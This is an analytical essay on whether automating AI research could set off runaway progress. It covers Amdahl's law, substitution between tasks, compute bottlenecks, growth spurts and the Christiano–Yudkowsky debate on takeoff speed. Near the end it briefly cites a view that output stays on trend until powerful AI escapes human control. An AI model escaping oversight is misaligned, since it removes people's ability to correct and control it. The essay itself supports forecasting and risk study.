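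Research teams face the same limit. The hypothetical company tripled its research effort, the most it could gain from automating coding, because coding was two-thirds of its researchers' work. Here f is the share of staff time that AI takes over, which can be much smaller than AI's share of the output. If writing code takes 30% of staff time and AI instantly writes 80% of the code, f is 0.24 and research effort rises by at most 32%.

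Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint in engineering as Claude has written more of the code, and that Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) suggests why some human work might remain even in tasks that AI appears to do alone. In Liang's model, some decisions in a task are new to the AI, so a person has to make them. Specifying the task, checking the result and correcting errors also take more work as the task gets bigger.

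Amdahl's formula, 1/(1 − f), and the feedback multiplier, 1/(1 − k), measure different things, although they have the same form and both equal ten at 0.9. Amdahl's formula gives the largest factor by which research effort can rise as soon as AI takes over a share f of the work. It does not depend on feedback, so it would apply equally to a bakery. The feedback multiplier applies only if improvements lead to further improvements, and it may take years to build up. A company could have f at 0.9 and k near zero, in which case a tenfold increase in effort would speed up progress only for a while.

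### Capability and efficiency

In the research equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model therefore separates two ways in which AI can improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, written here as f. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. For example, an AI that writes better code with the same computing power has become more efficient.

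The company assigns people and AI to tasks to get the most research done. While AI labour is plentiful, all the people work on tasks that AI cannot do. How much research gets done depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. At σ = 0, extra work elsewhere does not help at all, so the scarcest task limits the pace of research. Between 0 and 1, it helps somewhat, but every task remains essential.

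Two ceilings follow. If AI labour were unlimited, research effort could still not exceed

1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could do alone. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so automating half the tasks allows up to four times the effort, where Amdahl's law allows only twice. Very thorough automated analysis, for example, might spare a researcher some of the judgments that remain human work.

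The other limit on research effort is the total supply of labour, human plus AI. Even if AI could do every task, a company whose chips could run only as many AI researchers as it has human ones could at most double its effort.

### Plentiful AI labour

With σ at 0.5 and AI labour equal to M times human labour, research effort relative to people working alone is

1 / [f²/M + (1 − f)²]

until it reaches the limit of 1 + M. The AI share, a, is the first term in the brackets divided by the sum of both, if better software increases the supply of AI labour in proportion and leaves f unchanged. The table compares a company whose AI labour is 100 times its human labour with one that has equal amounts.

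| Tasks AI can do | Research effort, M = 100 | AI share a, M = 100 | Research effort, M = 1 | AI share a, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 22 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 55 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 101 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.5 |

When AI labour is plentiful, automating half the tasks quadruples research effort. But effort is then almost at the ceiling set by the tasks only humans can do, so 1% more AI labour raises it by only about 0.01%. If r is 0.8, the loop gain is 0.008 and feedback adds less than 1% to the long-run rate of progress. With 90% of tasks automated, feedback multiplies that rate by 1.6, and with 99% automated, by 4.8. The AI share rises more between 90% and 99% automation than it does over the first 90%.

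The direct uplift would be obvious long before the feedback loop became strong. If AI then automated the last few tasks within a year or so, the loop gain would rise steeply, leaving little time for feedback to build up.

How late the AI share rises depends on σ. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the share would be 0.05 with half of the tasks automated and 0.66 with 90% automated. At σ = 0, it would stay at zero until AI could do just over 99% of the tasks, then jump to 0.99. If σ were 1, the AI share would equal the share of tasks automated, so the last tasks would matter no more than the others.

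The remaining tasks also constrain research more as AI labour grows. Suppose AI labour grows another hundredfold, to 10,000 times human labour, while AI remains unable to do 1% of the tasks. Research effort rises to about 5,000 times the human level, but the AI share falls from 0.99 to 0.49 because the remaining 1% has become a constraint again.

Nobody can yet place a real company on this curve. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic researchers have sorted the company's model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far each is automated, but have published only totals. Epoch AI has drawn up a first public list of AI research tasks, in six categories, and suggests using such a list to track the fraction AI has automated. Without estimates of M and σ, even a reliable figure for f would leave a wide range of possible loop gains.

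### Scarce AI labour

With equal amounts of human and AI labour, effort doubles once AI can do half the tasks and then stops rising. Automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly, and people go back to some tasks that AI is able to do because there isn't enough AI labour to cover them all. The AI share is 0.5, because AI supplies half the labour.

This company therefore has a much stronger loop than the one with plentiful AI labour at 50% automation, although its uplift is half as large. When r is 0.8, its loop gain is 0.4.

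If AI labour is only a tenth of human labour, it can raise research effort by at most 10%. The AI share of research effort is then 0.09, so a small uplift comes with a weak feedback loop. As the software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, and the uplift and the strength of the loop rise together. When AI can do nearly every task, an uplift of 1.1 corresponds to an AI share of 0.09, an uplift of 2 to 0.5, and an uplift of 11 to 0.91.

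Uplift is a fair guide to the AI share when a company is short of AI labour, but not when tasks that only humans can do limit its progress.

### Whether automation can outrun the bottleneck

The AI shares in the table include only the gain from having more AI labour, but better software may also enable AI to do new tasks. Suppose a 1% improvement in software also shrinks the human-only share of tasks by 0.2%. Then, when AI labour is 100 times human labour, the AI share is about 0.40 at 50% automation and 0.65 at 90%. If the human-only share shrinks by 0.5% instead, the AI share is about 0.95 or higher at 50% automation and above.

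The late rise therefore depends on where AI's new abilities come from. If they come mostly from larger training runs that outside money and chips make possible, the loop can stay weak while automation advances. If they come from better algorithms, each newly automated task is part of the loop. New abilities may arrive in batches, in which case the loop gain could be high while AI takes over a group of tasks and fall afterwards.

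The same reasoning answers the claim that AI research cannot run away until AI does all of it. In Tadepalli's model some human-only tasks always remain, yet a runaway is still possible if their share shrinks quickly enough. Let μ (mu) be the percentage by which that share shrinks when software improves by 1%. If efficiency rises in step with the software level, a runaway requires both

r > 1 and r × μ/(1 − σ) > 1

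If the condition on r alone holds, the supply of AI labour grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If it fails, automating more tasks only spreads a slowly growing AI workforce more thinly. The other condition ensures that the limit set by human-only tasks rises fast enough. If that one fails, extra AI labour goes to tasks that already have plenty of it, and the remaining human tasks hold back overall progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

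With σ at 0.5 and μ at 0.2, the human-only tasks would prevent a runaway unless r exceeded 2.5. The AI share might be higher for a time, but it would eventually settle at 0.4. Tadepalli's central estimates suggest instead that these tasks would not prevent a runaway, with capability improving comfortably fast enough and efficiency only barely. They assume that μ stays constant, so that each further improvement in software lets AI remove the same fraction of the remaining human work. If the last tasks are unusually hard for AI, μ will fall when the company most needs it to stay high.

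The model of the whole economy by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. The acceleration would stop if a fixed set of tasks could only be done by humans, but it may continue if that set keeps shrinking.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power their experiments use. Even if a company automated every human task, its growing AI workforce could still have to wait for the same chips to run experiments.

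Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens if AI can fully replace human researchers but the stock of chips is fixed. The outcome depends on a different elasticity of substitution, the one between research labour and computing power for experiments. If it is above 1, labour can replace experiments, and the AI share approaches 1. If it is exactly 1, the AI share stays at labour's weight in research, as in Davidson's formula. If it is below 1, the AI share falls towards zero as AI labour grows. A lasting runaway would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case even a fixed team of humans would be enough to cause one.

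To estimate this elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured the size of this response and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1.

But the size of a useful experiment may grow with the size of the leading models. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate, counting how many experiments near the size of a leading model each company could afford. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the models had grown. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

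Neither number is reliable. If the first estimate were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed it. The second rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, which is the quantity the estimate is about. Both estimates also come from just 27 yearly observations.

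In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculated how much faster progress could get on today's chips, giving labour and computing power equal weight. With unlimited AI labour and an elasticity of σ, progress could be at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times as fast. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries give limits between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that runaway software progress would soon end. That estimate gives a limit of about 5.

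Davidson thinks most of these limits are implausibly low for AI research, and finds any limit under 10 hard to believe. He argues that unlimited researchers of superhuman ability could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. Economists have mostly measured what happens when the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a runaway would multiply AI labour many thousands of times. Their data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their ability or speed. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

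Davidson also argues that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the leading models matter, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of those. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could a decade ago. Davidson says that if they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over that period, but it did not.

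That is good evidence against a very strict bottleneck, but it comes from a period when training runs kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many algorithmic improvements have paid off mainly in large training runs. In an extreme version, better algorithms help only up to a level set by the size of the training run, and further ones add nothing until the run gets larger. In that case, past progress could have been fast because computing power was growing, and a feedback loop running on a fixed number of chips would stall.

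Davidson guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, progress can reach at most about 32 times today's pace. He concludes that within this range the bottleneck makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but his formula suggests that it would matter sooner. With a thousand times today's research labour, progress would be about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83, compared with 32 times at σ = 1. At 0.83, the AI share would also have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, leaving the loop less than half as strong.

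Human-only tasks can keep the loop gain low until AI takes them over, while a shortage of experiments can leave it high at first and reduce it as AI labour grows. Despite these bottlenecks, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a very large software runaway, defined as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

### Growth spurts

A loop can also exceed the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call these periods growth spurts, and expect them because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model development than others.

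In the earlier case, a model relies on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses 50 units of computing power and AI makes the one it can improve ten times as efficient, that process needs only 5 units. The total falls from 100 to 55, so the software as a whole is 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process could save at most the remaining 5 units, or 9% of the new total. Amdahl's law applies here to computing power just as it did to researchers' time.

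The loop's gain falls in proportion to the improved process's share of the total. If the gain starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once that process is 1.4 times as efficient, when the software as a whole has improved by only 17%. When the process is ten times as efficient, the gain is down to 0.22. The loop can recover only if AI learns to improve the other process too.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where results are cheap to check, such as making an existing model cheaper to run. Testing a new model architecture costs much more, so AI may help less there. They also cite an "apple-picking" model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which an AI system can find only improvements below a certain level of difficulty, like someone picking apples within reach. A new system may make rapid progress at first, but it soon runs out of improvements it can find, and progress slows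 until a more capable system can find harder ones. For the first few months, this could look much like the start of runaway progress.

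## Full automation of AI research with returns below one

Suppose AI automates all of AI research and the loop gain is still below one, because ideas get harder to find too quickly or experiments need too many chips. Progress then doesn't run away, but Greenblatt still expects it to speed up a great deal, for two reasons.

Full automation has two effects. The first is a sudden jump in research labour. A company that had a few thousand human researchers can run many more AI researchers, which also work faster and can pursue ideas that nobody had time for. The second is that extra computing power contributes more to progress, because new chips can run AI researchers as well as experiments and training. Greenblatt thinks hiring has contributed little to recent progress, even though companies have roughly tripled their staff each year, because the pool of good candidates is shrinking, newcomers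 take time to settle in, and people working in parallel get in one another's way. Greenblatt estimates that a year's hiring helps about as much as making the existing staff 1.3 times as fast. Computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and once chips can do the work of researchers, research labour grows with it.

The jump in labour from full automation causes a burst of progress that fades. The growing number of AI researchers raises the rate of progress for as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

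### The lasting rate

Davidson's calculation in the comments on Greenblatt's post covers only the lasting part. It starts from a company where people do the research, labour and computing power count equally, and both grow at the same rate, n. Software then improves at a rate of r × n. Full automation changes this in two steps:

1. Labour grows twice as fast, at 2n, because a doubling of computing power can run twice as many AI researchers and also train smarter ones. Research effort then grows at 0.5 × 2n + 0.5 × n = 1.5n, before any feedback.
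2. Feedback triples the result, since Davidson's loop gain is two-thirds.

Software therefore improves at 3 × 1.5 × r × n, which is 4.5 times the old rate. If computing power still grows as before and accounts for half of AI progress, with software accounting for the other half, overall progress is 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.75 times as fast. With a loop gain of 0.5, feedback only doubles the rate, so software progress is 3 times as fast and overall progress twice as fast. Davidson's later calculator, with his quick best guesses as inputs, gives 3.3 times for software and 2.1 times overall.

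These ratios depend on the rate of progress before automation. If Greenblatt is right about hiring, Davidson overestimates how much human labour contributed to that rate. If effective labour has been growing only half as fast as computing power, the old rate falls to 0.75 × r × n, and full automation makes software progress 6 times as fast instead of 4.5. An existing feedback loop lowers the ratio. If today's loop gain is already 0.2, software is improving 1.25 times as fast as it would without feedback, and full automation makes it only 3.6 times as fast as it is now.

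### A burst that fades

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, published at Forethought, models the initial burst of progress. It holds the stock of chips constant after full automation, so nothing in it sustains a lasting rate of progress. They combined several rough methods to estimate an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers, asked how much overall progress would speed up, gave answers from 2 to 20 times, which Davidson and Houlden convert to about 10 times for software alone. A simple economic formula gives 15 times, by multiplying a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers by a factor of 5.5 from having each of them think 30 times as fast.

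In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much algorithmic progress a company would make if it had the same computing power but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects that company to do much worse should also expect huge numbers of fast automated researchers to do much better. The argument supports a large burst of progress but doesn't establish how large, because going from few researchers to many may matter more than going from many to vast numbers.

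After the initial speed-up, each doubling of software in the simulation takes

2^(p × (1/k − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra labour, and its median value is 0.3. Davidson and Houlden's range for the loop gain runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with about 40% of the probability below one. At k = 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The table applies the formula to that case, leaving out the simulation's upper limit on how good software can get. Before automation, software doubled 4 times a year.

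| Initial speed-up | Doublings in year 1 | Doublings in year 2 | Doublings in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 12.6 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 21.6 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

With the median speed-up, the first year brings about three years' worth of software progress. Progress in the second year is close to the rate before automation, and in the third year it is slower. By then, the size of the initial speed-up has little effect on the rate of progress. A company that started 16 times as fast as another has used up the easy ideas sooner, so the two now improve at similar rates, although the first keeps its large lead in software.

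If computing power keeps growing, the pace of progress moves towards Davidson's lasting rate, not zero. In his main example, computing power triples every year and λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use. An initial speed-up of 8 would fall to about 5.4 after a year and then approach 4.5, while an initial speed-up of 2 would rise to about 3.1 and approach the same rate. A measurement taken soon after full automation could therefore be well above or below the lasting rate.

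### A near miss in the AI Futures Model

Greenblatt also looked at a simulated run that includes both effects, taken from the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, built the model to predict when AI will automate AI research and what will follow. The model separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. An "Automated Coder" can replace a company's entire coding staff. Full automation comes with a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which matches the best human's research taste and can replace everyone else. Computing power keeps growing throughout the run.

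Greenblatt chose a run that falls just short of runaway progress. In the year after full automation, AI advances as much as it would in a little over two years at the ordinary rate. It takes slightly less than a year to go from being able to do all AI research to beating top human experts at virtually every task that can be done remotely.

During the same year, AI's direct uplift to software research rises from 24-fold to 270-fold. This produces only two years of progress because ideas have become much harder to find by then, and most of the extra effort goes into overcoming that difficulty.

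Greenblatt suspects that the model somewhat underestimates the speed-up because, outside coding, it barely accounts for how many AI researchers there are or how fast they think. It also leaves out the option of switching to research that needs a lot of labour and few chips.

With this model's median settings, improvements in taste alone cannot sustain a runaway, because each doubling of the research uplift would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of runs. Yet the model gives a 43% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, so at least some runs get there without a runaway in taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate taste from engineering, so METR uses its model to forecast when automation will arrive, and warns that later progress could be faster than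 the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

### The years before full automation

AI will contribute to AI research before it can fully automate it. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to simulate this period. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software. That increase takes about 12 years with human effort and investment alone, but about 5 if AI automates part of the work along the way, so partial automation makes progress 2.4 times as fast on average.

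When Davidson varied the inputs, the median climb was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. The simulation also includes feedback through chip research and investment, and most of its runs end in a runaway. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, looked for settings that would prevent a runaway. There was none when extra researchers working in parallel added almost nothing, when bottlenecks were almost absolute, or when the model used its "conservative" preset.

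The AI Futures Model predicts smaller speed-ups before full automation than the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the same forecasters published in April 2025. If AI permanently doubled research output, software improvement would speed up only temporarily, but the earlier model assumed it would stay twice as fast forever. Correcting this mistake, and assuming smaller uplifts from the systems that come before full coding automation, made the forecast date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

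The 2026 version relies mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. AI Futures Project member Daniel Kokotajlo put it at about 2 when the update came out, and estimated that the part above 1 doubles every five months. Coding uplift would then reach 3 after five months and 5 after ten. After 21 months it would reach about 20, the level at which Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds that the full model's trend looks exponential for some time and steepens as it approaches that level. The model now also simulates the training run needed to use better software, which somewhat slows the later takeoff.

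A coding uplift of 17 would make research less than 17 times as fast. In the model, further gains in coding speed matter less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Full automation of research also requires taste, and in the median case it comes after full automation of coding.

The more earlier AI systems have sped up research, the less full automation adds. Davidson and Houlden give an example in which full automation makes software progress 30 times as fast as it would be without AI, but earlier systems have already made it 10 times as fast. The final step then only triples the pace. The earlier systems will also have used up many of the easiest ideas, so the remaining problems will be harder.

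They tried to allow for this by letting the boost build up over five years. The probability of getting at least three years of AI progress within one year stayed close to 60%. But they also assumed better returns and more room for improvement, because the simulation now began earlier, when software was less advanced, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a gradual build-up. Greenblatt considers five years unrealistically long and suggests a cruder correction, which measures the initial speed-up against the AI available eight months before full automation instead of against people working alone. With Greenblatt's own guesses for the other inputs, the first year then yields roughly 2.5 years of progress.

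The size of the jump depends on the bottlenecks within research. If automation adds little until AI can do the last tasks, most of the burst comes at the end. If each task speeds up research as it is automated, much of the burst will be over before full automation.

### Slower growth in chips and slow learning

Greenblatt acknowledges that computing power may be growing much more slowly by the time AI can do all the research. That would lower the lasting rate, because every term in Davidson's formula is proportional to n. If the growth of computing power halves, software progress in his main example is 2.25 times as fast as today instead of 4.5 times, and overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast. In the weaker case, with a loop gain of 0.5, software improves 1.5 times as fast, but the slower growth in chips cancels the gain, so overall progress is no faster than today. If the stock of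 chips stopped growing altogether, only the fading burst would remain.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised a different objection, which could apply even with plenty of chips. Current language models acquire deep skills mainly when a company trains a new version. Between releases they can reason very quickly, but only with the skills they already have. Much original research consists of learning one hard thing in order to learn the next, and if each step requires a new version, AI may be no faster at this than a person. The commenter accepts that such AI could automate research completely, but argues that it would do some kinds of research slowly and that the easy gains from the routine kind would soon run out.

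Greenblatt replied that this sounds like AI that automates perhaps 98% of AI research but still cannot find new methods. Greenblatt thought that AI able to take current methods to their limits would also be good enough at research in general to find the missing method. The commenter answered that the AI could find it, but not at a predictable speed, because the learner is the whole process of building successive models.

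This disagreement matters most for the size of the burst. In Davidson and Houlden's simple formula, the initial speed-up of 15 combines a factor of 5.5 from faster thinking with a factor of 2.8 from having more researchers. If thinking faster doesn't help AI learn faster, the initial speed-up could be closer to 2.8. The effect on the lasting rate is less clear. Waiting for each release lengthens the generation time, which delays feedback without weakening it. But if better models don't help with research that needs new deep skills, the loop gain is lower. The commenter still gave a 50% chance that AI that could learn faster than human researchers and speed up even this kind of research would set off a takeoff by 2032 or 2033.

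## The argument that acceleration must be visible before the threshold

Full automation brings a smaller jump if earlier AI systems have already made research much faster. People who expect a slow takeoff think earlier systems will do this, and that the rest of the world will be able to see it happening. In terms of the loop gain, k, their argument has five premises:

1. AI that is mediocre at AI research will exist before AI that is excellent at it.
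2. Mediocre AI already makes research faster.
3. Because AI improves step by step, the loop gain rises gradually.
4. A gradual rise in the loop gain produces a growing multiplier, so progress speeds up well before k reaches one.
5. The speed-up shows in things that outsiders can measure.

If all five premises hold and AI progress has not yet sped up, the threshold is still far away. The first premise comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay that much of the later debate responds to. The other four restate the slow view in terms of the research equation.

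### A worse version comes first

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and that it would have almost as big an impact. He thinks this pattern has held for most of the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He granted that mediocre AI might come before excellent AI, but objected that "before" could mean five days, not five years. He argued that an almost critical pile of uranium existed an hour before the first critical one, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on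 the world.

Christiano answers the last example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. AI companies do select for it, so an ability that makes AI much more useful should appear early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI might develop differently, not that it will develop smoothly, and he cited humans as proof that a small change in design can bring new abilities in many fields at once.

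The premise, as worded, has come true. In 2021 Christiano predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. But a system of a different kind could still appear later, as in the chimpanzee example. This progress also doesn't show how long it takes to get from mediocre systems to excellent ones.

### From useful help to faster research

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from the early years of coding assistants, already described a minor acceleration from models that helped with programming, chip design and the training of other models. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI researchers beginning to use AI to speed up their work.

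But AI's help with one task may not speed up research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues mention an influential 2025 study in which AI made software developers less productive. Yudkowsky pressed the same point in his discussion with Christiano, asking whether research would have sped up if AI accelerated every part of it except the work of journal editors. Christiano said he was counting the whole field's output, including the effect of any bottlenecks. He expected AI to double that output at some point, and accepted that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers always prevented it.

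He does think a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start. The visible build-up therefore depends on companies using AI as soon as it helps. Competition gives them a strong reason to, and in 2026 they do. If a long ban on using AI in AI research were suddenly repealed, there would be no build-up to serve as a warning.

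### Whether the loop gain rises gradually

Steady improvement in AI does not guarantee a steady rise in k, because the tasks in research are complements and the AI share can stay low until AI can do nearly all of them. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* makes the more general objection that a smooth takeoff requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove. Defenders of the slow view can argue that if any one ingredient were both easy and powerful, companies would already have added it and something else would be holding AI back, but they can't make this argument about every ingredient.

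Computing power is one candidate for the slow bottleneck. A commenter on the same essay expects that, around the level of the best humans, ten times as much compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability. If that rate held from 2 standard deviations above the human median to 7.5, which the commenter counts as strongly superhuman, AI would need about 4.6 tenfold increases in compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would take more than seven years, or a little over four if better software also tripled the value of each chip every year. These are rough guesses about ability, not about k, but they suggest that the climb would take years rather than days.

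Christiano expects a gradual rise for a different reason. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he treated total progress as the sum of what people and AI contribute, with AI's part growing faster. On this view, AI overtakes people when it is about as fast as they are, so progress at that point runs on roughly the same timescale as human research. He argued that an AI able to double its own capability in ten seconds would have overtaken people earlier, when doubling took it a year. He estimated that AI, at the point of overtaking people, would take around a year, not weeks, to become twice as impactful.

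The argument assumes that AI's contribution passes through the intermediate levels slowly enough for the acceleration to be visible. If the contribution triples every year, it takes about two years to go from a tenth of the human contribution to an equal one, but if it grows a hundredfold a year, it takes six months. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could compare the speeds of the AI and human contributions, and asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution.

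### How much warning a gradual rise gives

Yudkowsky's most technical objection is that a small improvement in AI could have a very large effect near the self-improvement threshold of k = 1. In a nuclear pile, where k is the multiplication factor, a chain reaction dies out at 0.999 but grows at 1.001.

The two factors eventually lead to different results, but this happens quickly in a reactor only because its generations last a fraction of a second. With the values used earlier (λ = 0.5 and outside inputs tripling every year), a company whose loop gain jumped from zero to 0.999 would be making progress 5.17 times as fast after three years. If the gain jumped to 1.001 instead, progress would be 5.22 times as fast, a difference too small for anyone to detect.

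This answers the objection, but it also weakens the case for visible acceleration. If progress looks ordinary for years when the loop gain is just above one, it also looks ordinary when the gain is just below one. Outsiders might still notice the speed-up that has built up by the time the gain reaches one. The table is based on a steady rise in loop gain from zero to one, and uses a speed-up of 1.5 as the point where people might agree that something has changed.

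| Length of the climb | Speed-up at the threshold | Time left when the speed-up reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | None |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 8 months |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 22 months |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 5 years |

The climb has to last at least about 2.9 years for progress to be twice as fast by the threshold. If researchers working in parallel never got in one another's way (λ = 1), 17 months would be enough, while at λ = 0.3 the climb would have to last almost five years. Yudkowsky suggested that mediocre and excellent self-improvement might be a month apart. In that case the speed-up from feedback at the threshold would be about 2%.

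So the fourth premise is true of slow climbs and false of fast ones. Direct uplift from newly automated tasks helps it somewhat.

Even Christiano's version leaves little time. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after six months, and again after three more. If that series continued, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar pattern, in which the early stages take slightly less time than expected and the late stages take much less.

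### Who would notice

Staff at the AI companies would notice acceleration first. They use new models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power and labour went into each result. Outsiders lack most of this information. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest gaps are how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies sometimes disclose part of this. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but outsiders can't calculate a loop gain from that without knowing the starting share.

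However, people inside AI companies may still misjudge how much research is accelerating. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported is very likely too high, and a person who finishes tasks faster may not know whether the whole project is moving faster. Forethought recommends monitoring for early signs of runaway software progress, which would require companies to measure the pace of their research rather than rely on staff impressions.

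The effect shows up later and smaller in benchmark scores, because they depend on computing power as well as software. If each accounts for half of progress, doubling the rate of software progress makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, and the 1.3-fold speed-up after a one-year climb becomes 1.15. A company can also produce a steeper trend without any feedback by spending more. When Yudkowsky asked what could go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress, Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve when the resources invested stay the same. Both measures would help separate software progress from added spending. Outsiders can attempt both, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024.

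Revenue and GDP are the least direct measures of AI's feedback into AI research. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until powerful AI escapes human control, because regulation and slow adoption will keep it there. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes just as long, and AI that could build houses would not help where building them is illegal. Christiano replies that deployment will also speed up gradually. Weak AI spreads slowly and very powerful AI will spread fast, so AI of intermediate power should spread at an intermediate speed.

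Output may also react late for an arithmetic reason. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could advance gradually and yet make little difference to GDP until it is almost transformative. Christiano responded with a simple model in which world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI output grows from one to three times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to the human level. Together with ordinary growth, that slightly more than doubled world output, so the model just passes his test for a slow takeoff.

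If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. Over the previous four years, AI would have added about 12% to the total, far short of a doubling. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grows at a constant rate throughout. In the same discussion he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by that definition, from 30% to between 40 and 50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary. He also said the result could depend on how one values AI research relative to other mental work.

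### Faster research in an economy that stays on trend

Cunningham and colleagues show how AI software progress could accelerate without a matching rise in economic output, even if adoption were instant. Their condition for runaway software progress includes only the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms, because only those feed back into research. The broad abilities that raise economic output are a by-product that the feedback loop does not need.

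Better software normally improves both AI research ability and broad abilities, but the effect on broad abilities can weaken. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency raises some measure of broad ability by 10%. If software efficiency starts doubling twice as often, but each doubling now adds only 5%, broad ability improves at about the same pace as before, so the faster research gives no reason to expect faster economic growth.

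This could happen because an improvement to an algorithm is easy to check. An AI system can run the code, see whether it is faster and try again, thousands of times. Much of software development and mathematics works the same way. Most paid work is messier, and the data needed to learn it may be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, runaway progress is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. They allow that narrow gains could spread. For example, a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples while in use, which would soon improve everything else.

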